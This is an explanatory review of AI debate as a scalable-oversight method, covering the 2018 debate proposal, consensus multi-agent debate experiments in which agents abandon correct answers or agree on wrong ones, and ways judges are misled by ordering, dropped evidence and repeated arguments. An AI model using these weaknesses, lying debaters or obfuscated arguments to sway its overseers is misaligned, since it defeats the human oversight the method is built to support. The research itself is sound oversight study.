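# AI debate as a judge of truth: how debates correct errors, how correct claims get lost, and what has been tried against it

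## What an AI debate is and why it might find the truth

In an AI debate, AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and then a judge or the systems themselves decide the answer based on what the systems wrote. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Since 2023, other researchers have used a related procedure to get better answers from language models. Both groups hope that mistakes are more likely to be noticed if another system can challenge them.

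Sometimes a debate replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had two copies of a language model work on a school problem. Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%, and the question is how many people came if Kelly is right. The first copy wrote 1.2x = 48 and got 40, the correct answer. The second took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. Each copy then read the other's solution. The first objected that the other solution misread the percentage, but then did the same subtraction itself and got 38.4. The second agreed and rounded to 38, and in the third round both answered 38. Neither copy had found a fault in the equation 1.2x = 48 or checked the new answer against the problem (38.4 plus 20% is about 46, not 48). The correct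 solution was still in the transcript, which is everything the debaters have said, in order, as the judge or the other agents read it, but neither copy was defending it any more.

### Why a judge might need help

Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model read their responses and mark which are good. This works as long as the supervisor can tell good responses from bad ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge the work of a more capable AI system.

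Debate is one of these methods. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrived at it by asking how much help a supervisor needs with different tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's own skill, but the person can recognise a good result. Supervision is harder still when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unaided. A system that points out flaws would help, but its objections may have flaws of their own, which must be pointed out too. A debate continues this process, with objections to objections, until what is left is simple enough for the person to decide.

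### The 2018 proposal

In its simplest version the game has two debaters and a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning.

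The judge might be told to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose what to argue for, so no rule forces either side to lie. They can be two copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. The debates are meant mainly for training. Once the model has learned to give answers that hold up under criticism, its users can take the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, stressed this point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A single transcript in which one side seems to have won is evidence for that side's answer only if the opponent argued well and raised the criticisms that mattered. The procedure is meant to supply the right training signal over many debates.

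The case for debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate does not end just because the judge feels certain, since after Bob's first move the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii, because changing her argument would count as conceding.

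Later statements in a debate are supposed to outweigh earlier ones. The passport objection should beat "Bali is warmer", and the reply about expedited service should beat the objection. The procedure goes wrong when a later statement wins without refuting anything, as happened with 38.4 in the concert problem.

### Why one path through the tree can be enough

The full reason for choosing Bali would be a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, but a debate follows only one branch. A numerical example, scaled down from one that Irving and colleagues give, shows why this can be enough. Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is false, and she must split that one too.

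| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime, and the judge, who knows that 15 is 3 times 5, gives the win to Bob. The judge checked only one of the tree's sixteen leaves. Alice could choose where to put the extra prime but couldn't get rid of it, because her counts for the two halves always had to add up to the number she was defending. If she had said 6 and split it truthfully, every count would have been right and Bob would have lost wherever he attacked. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers needs thirty rounds.

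Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, H can decide the questions in the class P. If one system may hand H a piece of evidence x, the question becomes whether there is an x for which H says yes:

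∃x H(q, x)

This gives the class NP, the questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies the right evidence. With an opponent who may reply y, the first debater needs an x that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". The theorem is that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of all questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for all", and a debate plays the formula out turn by turn. PSPACE contains NP and, most complexity theorists believe, much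 more, so in theory a weak judge with two strong debaters can settle far more questions than a weak judge who only checks evidence from one side.

The theory, though, assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The prime-counting example depends on the second assumption, because Bob must know at every step which half contains the false count. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is too many for any computer when n = 200. A real Bob might be sure that Alice's count is wrong without knowing which half to attack. An argument that leaves him in that position is called an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

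### The first experiment, and the first worries

No language model could carry on a debate in 2018, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole picture each claimed a digit and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge. The judge then chose the claim that better fitted those pixels. Irving and colleagues fixed in advance which player was honest, and counted a picture as correctly judged only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

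Much of this gain came from a rule that the liar had to commit to a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When Irving and colleagues dropped the rule and let the liar win with any wrong guess by the judge, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result suggests that an opponent who picks the next pixel can undo a misleading selection of evidence. It provides little evidence about how debate handles false statements, because players could not lie about a pixel as debaters can in words. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which people argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and could reveal a single pixel each. They found lying extremely difficult in this game but did not test this formally.

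They described several ways debate might fail. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a false opening statement that the judge likes may survive any reply. Many real judgments weigh several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows only one. Training may go in circles if both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and one then starts lying again and wins. Anyone who runs a debate can check whether it has converged by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement near the end still swings the judge to the other side, it has not converged, and the verdict depends on where the debate happened to stop.

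### Judged debate and consensus debate

The debate on the concert problem had no judge. Du and colleagues gave the same question to several copies of a model, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own, for a few rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formally describe the same procedure in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, with a majority vote over the last round's answers as the result. With three copies and two rounds, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic problems to 81.8%, from 67.0% for a single model and 69.0% for a majority vote without any exchange.

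Both procedures are called debate, and the literature does not distinguish them consistently. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses "multi-agent debate", the usual name for Du and colleagues' procedure, but its prompts assign each debater an answer to defend and leave the decision to a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does distinguish the two explicitly. Below, "judged debate" means that AI debaters argue before a separate, usually weaker, judge that gives the verdict. "Consensus debate" means that several models read one another's answers, revise their own, and reach the result by agreement or vote.

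Correct claims get lost in different ways in judged and consensus debates. In a judged debate, the debater who made the claim has every incentive to keep defending it, so if the verdict is wrong, the judge has misjudged an argument that was still being made. In a consensus debate, the agent with the right answer can give it up. Wynn and colleagues found that models often do, and when every agent with the right answer does, the group agrees on a wrong one. In the concert problem, a judged debate would have rewarded the first copy for sticking to 40 and pointing out that 38.4 plus 20% is not 48, though the judge might not have followed the arithmetic.

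### What it means to correct an error

Error correction also means something different in each procedure. In a judged debate, it happens when the judge favours the wrong answer at first and then switches to the right one. The judge has to be asked for an answer before the debate, because otherwise a correct verdict could just mean that the judge already knew the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. Accuracy among their human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

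A consensus debate corrects an error when an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one. This can happen even when no agent starts with the right answer. Du and colleagues show an example in which two chatbots, ChatGPT and Bard, work out how long a download takes if a forced restart sends it back to the beginning. Their first answers, 120 and 100 minutes, were both wrong, but ChatGPT reached the correct answer of 160 after reading Bard's attempt. However, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that pressure from a majority suppresses independent correction.

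Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure hides this. If debate corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same even though ten correct claims have been lost. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, so that they could count changes in both directions.

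A judge may do better after reading any well-informed text, so even a real gain from debate needs a comparison. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. In Carro and colleagues' version, the judge questions the consultant for as many rounds as the debate has, and the consultant defends the true statement in one run and the false one in another. Human judges' accuracy did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

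Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not have given is an artificially weak baseline, which makes debate look better than it is. In their own experiments, one debater, the proposer, works out an answer and argues for it. The other is a critic, a debater who assesses or attacks the proposer's answer. In these experiments, the critic is free to agree. Their version of consultancy removes the critic and keeps the proposer, who still defends its own answer.

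## Letting the agents decide among themselves

Consensus debate needs no separate judge because the agents reach the verdict themselves. This works only if reading one another's answers moves the agents towards the truth more often than away from it.

### What happens in each round

In Wynn and colleagues' version, the agents first answer without seeing one another's work. In each later round, every agent receives everyone's last response, including its own, and is prompted to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". All agents update at the same time, and the vote comes after two such rounds.

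Other researchers change what each agent reads. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compare three layouts, in which every agent reads all the others, each agent reads only some of the others, or a central agent merges the responses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, pass on only a summary of the previous round, so an argument disappears once the agents stop repeating it. Many systems also end the debate as soon as all agents agree.

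The agents could simply vote on their first answers. Debating is worth the extra computation only if the vote after the last round is better than the vote before the first. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can drop a right answer without finding any fault in it, as happened in the concert problem.

### The arithmetic of switching

Suppose that before a round a share *a* of the agents' answers is right. During the round, a share *c* of the right answers turns wrong and a share *w* of the wrong answers turns right. The new accuracy is

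a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

The first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that start wrong and get corrected. If a = 0.80, c = 0.10 and w = 0.30, accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as a right one. The group starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it loses 8 percentage points and gains only 6.

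If the rates stay the same, accuracy drops to 0.768 in the next round and then to about 0.761. It settles where losses and gains are equal:

ac = (1 − a)w, which gives a = w/(w + c) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

This result doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. A group that starts at 0.60 with the same rates climbs to 0.66 after one round and continues towards 0.75. The same switching rates therefore improve a group that starts below 0.75 and harm one that starts above it. To avoid losing accuracy, a group with accuracy a needs w to be at least a/(1 − a) times c, which is 4 times at 80% accuracy and 9 times at 90%.

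The formula for a single round always holds, because it only counts answers. The formula for the resting point also assumes constant rates, but real agents' rates change with the round and with how many others agree with them. Both formulas give the average agent's accuracy, and a vote among the agents can be more or less accurate than the average agent.

### Right agents that give way

Wynn and colleagues built ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three. They gave each group 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated this with five random seeds. On common-sense questions, the vote was less accurate after the debate in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, it was less accurate in seven groups. On school mathematics, it was more accurate in six groups. Many of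 these changes are individually within the margin of error, but accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases.

Accuracy fell because, among the answers that changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and agents that had resisted in the first round switched more often in the second. Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents put correctness ahead of agreement, using a prompt that promised a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one and told them to maximise their total. This did not significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them. Because the payoff appeared only in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether training agents on such a reward would help.

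*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports both majority pressure and a large gain from debate on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the agents must work out from the players' statements who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. Three agents discuss one player at a time, and each can revise its view of that player before they move on. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer over 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%.

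Even so, the average agent's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four players, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. The switching arithmetic helps explain this, since agents that start out mostly wrong have few correct answers to lose. The format probably helps too, because each discussion concerns one small claim that an agent can check against the others. But these figures only compare answers before and after the debate, so they can't show how much of the gain came from learning from other agents and how much came from working through the puzzle a second time.

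A good argument also helps only if the agents reading it can recognise it. In the same study, another model rated the agents' reasoning for soundness. Agents that followed sound reasoning ended up right more than 90% of the time, but most models were right less than 55% of the time when they did not follow it. In eight-player puzzles, teammates of GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time when it offered a good argument, compared with 93% for teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The study concludes that weak agents cannot judge the quality of arguments. Part of the 13-point difference may arise simply because a strong agent's teammates tend to be the weaker members of the group.

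The more accurate agents already are, the more correct answers debate can overturn. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used small language models to judge whether other models' solutions were correct, given a reference answer. In its debates, three agents first gave independent verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If they never agreed unanimously, the majority decided. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration, whether the three agents were different models or copies of one model. The best single judges were right about 89.5% of the time. At that level, a wrong agent must be more than eight times as likely to switch as a right one to keep accuracy from falling.

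### Agreement on a wrong answer

A wrong consensus, in which all agents agree on an incorrect answer, is especially dangerous because it looks exactly like success. Wang and colleagues measured how often it happens with three different models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The agents answered 4,158 exam questions with ten options each, from eight subjects, and debated for three rounds after their first answers. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions. The number of these that had ended in unanimous error grew with every round:

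| After round | Disputed questions that ended in wrong consensus | Share of the 1,963 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 278 | 14.2% |
| 2 | 414 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 469 | 23.9% |

The rate was highest in law, at 34.8%, and lowest in mathematics, at 12.1%. On another 117 questions, the agents agreed at the start and were unanimously wrong by the end. In total, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous verdicts, about one in seven, were wrong.

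Not all of these 469 cases are correct claims that got lost, since the agents may each have had a different wrong answer. The majority vote became more accurate over the debate in all eight subjects, rising from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering and from 60.8% to 66.7% in law. Debate therefore produced both more right answers and more unanimous wrong ones, as the agents came to agree on almost everything. Losing that disagreement matters to someone who has to act on the verdict, because it had been a sign that the answer might be wrong.

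Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, looked at how debates fail by sorting 100 failed cases by hand into four categories:

- **Collective delusion**, in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions, made up 65% of the cases.
- **Selection failure**, in which the correct answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it, made up 17%.
- **Incorrect conformity**, in which an agent with the right answer gives in to a wrong consensus, shared the remaining 18% with the next category.
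- **Context degradation** covers debates that decay into repetition or broken formatting.

By this count, a correct claim was available in at least 17 and at most 35 of the 100 failures. Better protection of correct claims could not have prevented most of the others, because the agents shared the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often the agents would have been right without a debate.

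### Why debate might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues argue against expecting any benefit from the exchange of answers. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer. The chance that it gives a particular answer equals that answer's share of the tally. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has read to its tally.

Suppose that an agent's tally has a total of S, and that the correct answer's share is p. The agent reads m answers, and on average their authors also have a probability p of being right. The expected new share of the correct answer is

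(Sp + mp)/(S + m) = p

For example, an agent with 8 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has p = 0.8. If it reads five answers, it can expect four of them to be right, which gives 12 points out of 15, or 0.8 again. Five right answers would raise the share to 0.87 and two would lower it to 0.67, but these changes average out over many debates. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the advantage a group of agents has over a single one.

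The proof assumes that each agent reads others who are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group as a whole. The stronger assumption is that agents only count answers. An answer backed by a flawless derivation counts the same as one reached by a blunder, so a true answer can't gain an advantage over a false one. Because this assumption nearly contains the conclusion, the model is useful mainly as a baseline for what would happen if agents ignored one another's reasoning.

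If the martingale holds, switches away from right answers balance switches towards them on average, so ac = (1 − a)w at every level of accuracy. With a = 0.80 and w = 0.30, c would have to be 0.075. Experiments have found departures from this balance in both directions. Wynn and colleagues found more switches away from right answers than towards them, so their agents did worse than agents that only count answers. In the logic puzzles, average accuracy more than doubled with four players, which counting alone could not produce.

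Choi and colleagues report that their agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat over the rounds, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. A single Qwen2.5-7B model solved 81.4% of their arithmetic problems, while a vote among five copies after three rounds of debate was right on only 67.0%. Even if all five copies were right whenever the vote was right, and two were right whenever it was wrong, their average accuracy after debate would have been only about 80%, and it was probably well below that.

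Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five agents make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they debate until they are unanimous and their average accuracy stays at 80%, the vote is also right only 80% of the time. Voting improves accuracy because agents make different errors, and debating until they all agree removes those differences.

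### Voting without talking

The simplest alternative to debate is to take the most common of several independent answers. Choi and colleagues compared this with debates among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared a vote over five answers with debates among three copies, on seven sets of text questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The debate figures for Choi and colleagues are from the two-round debate in which all agents read one another's responses.

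| Study | Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| | InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

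In Choi and colleagues' comparison, voting outperformed debate while using fewer answers, since each round of debate requires another five. With Qwen, debate's entire deficit came from arithmetic, where voting reached 99.0% and debate 76.0%; the two methods were level on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, debate still trailed by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

Voting and debate use closer amounts of computation in Li and colleagues' comparison, with five answers for the vote and at least six for the debate, although debating agents must also read the earlier responses. Debate scores slightly higher for four of the five models, by at most 1.3 points. Du and colleagues' 2023 arithmetic result showed a far larger advantage for debate. Together, these results give no reason to expect more than a small gain over voting, and they include some large losses.

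Wang and colleagues found that the vote after three rounds of debate beat the vote before them in every subject, but most of this benefit could come from a second look at the question. They also had each model review its own answer for three rounds without seeing the other models' answers. DeepSeek-R1 on its own reached 78.3% in engineering, compared with 80.0% for the debate, and 88.7% in chemistry, compared with 88.6%. It was never more than 2.5 points behind the debate in any subject, and it needed four responses per question instead of twelve. One argument for using several models is that a builder might not know in advance which of the three is best at reviewing its own work.

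### Protecting right answers during the debate

If agents give up right answers too easily, the protocol could stop them. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version of this, in which they froze each agent as soon as it gave the correct answer, so that it repeated that answer in every later round. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for voting. No real system can freeze agents this way, because it would have to know the correct answer already. The improvement also overstates how much accuracy the agents had been losing by giving up right answers, because agents with wrong answers try again each round and the rule keeps any attempt that happens to succeed.

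Their practical versions use the majority answer in place of the correct one. Under one rule, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. Under the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise generates a new answer. These rules raised accuracy after five rounds to 75.2% and 75.8%, which recovered most of the accuracy lost in the debate but fell short of the 76.9% reached by voting without debate. Both rules also protect a wrong majority as much as a right one, and neither helps an agent that is the only one with the right answer.

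### Mixing models

Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so a group of different models might catch more of them. Li and colleagues tested mixed groups on three sets of text questions. The mixed groups averaged 72.9% accuracy, the same as copies of the best model, while copies of the worst model averaged 63.6%. On questions with images, the mixed groups reached 61.9%, slightly below the best model's 62.6% and far above the worst model's 29.3%. Mixing models therefore protects a builder from relying entirely on a bad one, but it is rarely more accurate than using copies of the best model.

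A weak agent can also make the others less accurate. When Wynn and colleagues grouped one Mistral agent with two Llama agents, a vote on their first answers was right on 51.8% of the MMLU questions, and debate reduced this to 43.6%. On the same benchmark, debate improved the group with one agent of each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, so the effect depends on which models are combined.

Li and colleagues also tested a method in which one agent must argue against the other. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 38.2% on the text questions, compared with 51.0% for a single answer. With the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell much less, from 65.3% to 63.6%. An agent that must object will object even when the answer is right, and a weak model is less able to detect that the objection has no substance.

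### When to stop, and when not to decide

More rounds of debate rarely help. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five when all agents read one another's responses. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated or levelled off with more rounds. A small, fixed number of rounds is therefore a sensible default.

Stopping at the first unanimous answer saves more computation, but the agents may all be wrong. When Wang and colleagues' agents settled engineering questions this way before the final round, 17.4% of their answers were wrong. Waiting until the answers stop changing has the same weakness, because a group can settle on an error.

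Wang and colleagues propose a system that can decline to answer. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these across agents. It uses half of the questions, whose answers are known, to set a threshold that the correct option clears about 95% of the time. For a new question, every option above the threshold goes on a shortlist. If the list has only one option, the system acts on it. If there are several, a person chooses from the list. The system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into sets of answers with a known error rate.

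The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time over many questions of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Lists with a single option may be right less often than that. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it does not hold if the system stops at the first round that leaves one option.

After the last round, the method flagged 480 of the 586 cases of wrong consensus, or 81.9%. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the agents had correctly agreed, so a person would have to review more than two correct verdicts for every wrong one caught. About 4% of the unflagged unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous verdicts. A much simpler rule, acting only when the average probability of the top answer was at least 95%, did almost as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong verdicts and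 flagged 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and the shortlist, but catches few errors that the simpler rule would miss.

Both rules depend on the agents being less confident when they are wrong, and debate weakens this signal. In engineering, the average probability an option needed to stay on the shortlist fell from 2.5% before the debate to 0.5% after it, because the agents had sometimes dismissed the correct answer almost completely. In mathematics, where the agents were usually right and very confident, the method flagged only 11.4% of wrong verdicts. In law, it flagged 97.5% of wrong verdicts but also 95.9% of correct ones, so a person would have had to decide nearly every question.

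## What a judge loses in a full transcript

A judge may decide against a correct claim even though it stays in the debate transcript and a debater keeps defending it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), AI debaters argued over who stole a diamond necklace. One debater correctly accused Fiona, whose high heels could have left the marks in the bedroom carpet. The other, who spoke second and used more words, accused a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. One human judge mentioned both clues but found the pockets more persuasive and chose the colonel.

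This judge noticed the heel marks but gave them too little weight. Later text could have this effect in three ways:

- **Position.** The judge gives early passages less weight than later ones.
- **Lost evidence.** Later rounds restate the case but leave out some of its evidence, and the judge relies on the restatement.
- **Double counting.** The judge treats each repetition of an argument as new evidence.

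A builder needs to know which of these is happening, because each calls for a different remedy. For example, swapping the order of the speeches might correct for position but wouldn't reduce repetition.

### How repetition can outweigh a proof

Suppose that a judge starts out undecided between a true answer and a false one. Early in the debate, one side gives a proof that favours the truth 20 to 1, meaning that the judge would be 20 times as likely to see such a proof if the answer were true. Six later speeches then each favour the error 2 to 1. If the six speeches are independent, their odds multiply to 2⁶ = 64, and the probability of the true answer is

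20/(20 + 64) = 24%

If all six speeches make the same argument in different words, the judge has learned only one thing from them. The probability is then

20/(20 + 2) = 91%

The transcript is the same length in both cases, and no debater has pointed out a fault in the proof. A judge who doesn't notice the repetition will be fairly confident in the wrong answer.

The other two mechanisms also weaken the proof in the same example. If the judge gives the proof only half its weight, it favours the truth by about 4.5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The figure is the square root of 20, because two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would together favour the truth by 20 to 1. A restatement that leaves out a key step might favour the truth by only 3 to 1.

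| What the judge does | Odds for the truth | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 20 to 2 | 91% |
| Gives the early proof half its weight | 4.5 to 2 | 69% |
| Relies on a restatement without the key step | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Counts one argument six times | 20 to 64 | 24% |

Double counting does the most damage here because its effect grows with every speech, while each of the judge's other mistakes happens once. Five speeches are enough to make this judge favour the false claim, or three if the judge also gives the proof half the weight it deserves. A judge who counts each repetition as half a new argument still gives the truth a 64% probability, so discounting repetition even partly helps a lot.

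Double counting can favour the truth as well as the error. In a judged debate with equal turns, the honest debater could repeat the proof six times, and a judge who double-counts would be far too confident in the truth. Double counting is most dangerous when the honest debater spends its turns answering new objections while its opponent repeats itself. It is also a serious danger in a consensus debate, where several agents may repeat one mistake while a single agent has the right answer.

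### Whether order changes the verdict

The simplest way to test whether position affects a judge is to show it the same two texts in both orders and check whether it prefers the same one both times. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using pairs of answers to 650 questions. In a preliminary check, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama-3-8B on 76.2%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges in the main experiment, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where the answers all came from one model and differed little in quality.

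These rates show that a judge's verdict on two similar answers can depend on something other than their content. Some of this inconsistency is randomness, since a model can give different verdicts on the same input. The rates don't show whether judges prefer the earlier or the later answer, and the judges compared separate answers with no rebuttals.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used actual debates in which people had already marked which arguments attack or support which others. They scored each argument with a formula called QuAD. Every argument starts with the same strength, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower, and a strong attacker lowers it more than a weak one. Four language models from 2024 saw only the text of the arguments, in order, and had to rank them from strongest to weakest.

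The table shows how closely the models' rankings matched the formula's in 19 short debates on varied topics. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. Each model did the task with an instruction alone and with an instruction plus three example debates, which came with a written analysis of which arguments attack or support which.

| Quarter of the arguments | By position, instruction only | By position, with examples | By length, instruction only | By length, with examples |
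|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest or shortest | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Third | −0.04 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Latest or longest | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Agreement didn't rise towards the end of the debate, as it should have if the only problem were that judges forgot early arguments. With only an instruction, the models did worst on the third quarter. When they were also given examples, they did worst on the earliest arguments, which is consistent with forgetting, but nearly as badly on the latest. Early arguments may also be harder to score because they have had time to attract more replies. The debates had 13 arguments on average, so each quarter contains only about three per debate, and some of the variation is probably noise. The effect of argument length is clearer. With only an instruction, the models did best on the shortest arguments,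 and adding examples removed almost all of the difference.

Sanayei and colleagues found better evidence that order matters by shuffling the arguments in each debate. They didn't change which arguments attacked or supported which, so the formula's scores stayed the same. When Llama-3-70B was given examples, its correlation with the formula fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on longer ones taken from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The model was therefore relying partly on the natural order of the conversation to judge how strong each argument was. These figures measure agreement with a formula, though, and an argument with a high score can still be false.

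### Evidence that disappears between rounds

Lost evidence is easier to measure, because researchers can list the facts at the start and check which ones the agents still mention later. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) did this for consensus debates on moral dilemmas and news topics. GPT-5 split the background of each issue into short facts and marked those whose omission could change the judgment. Human annotators agreed with these marks about 77% of the time. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no, then discussed the issue with the other agents for three rounds.

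The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still stated after each round, when all agents read one another's responses. Before the discussion, the figure was almost 100% in every case.

| Model | Topic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Moral dilemmas | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| | News | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 | Moral dilemmas | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
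| | News | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Moral dilemmas | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| | News | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

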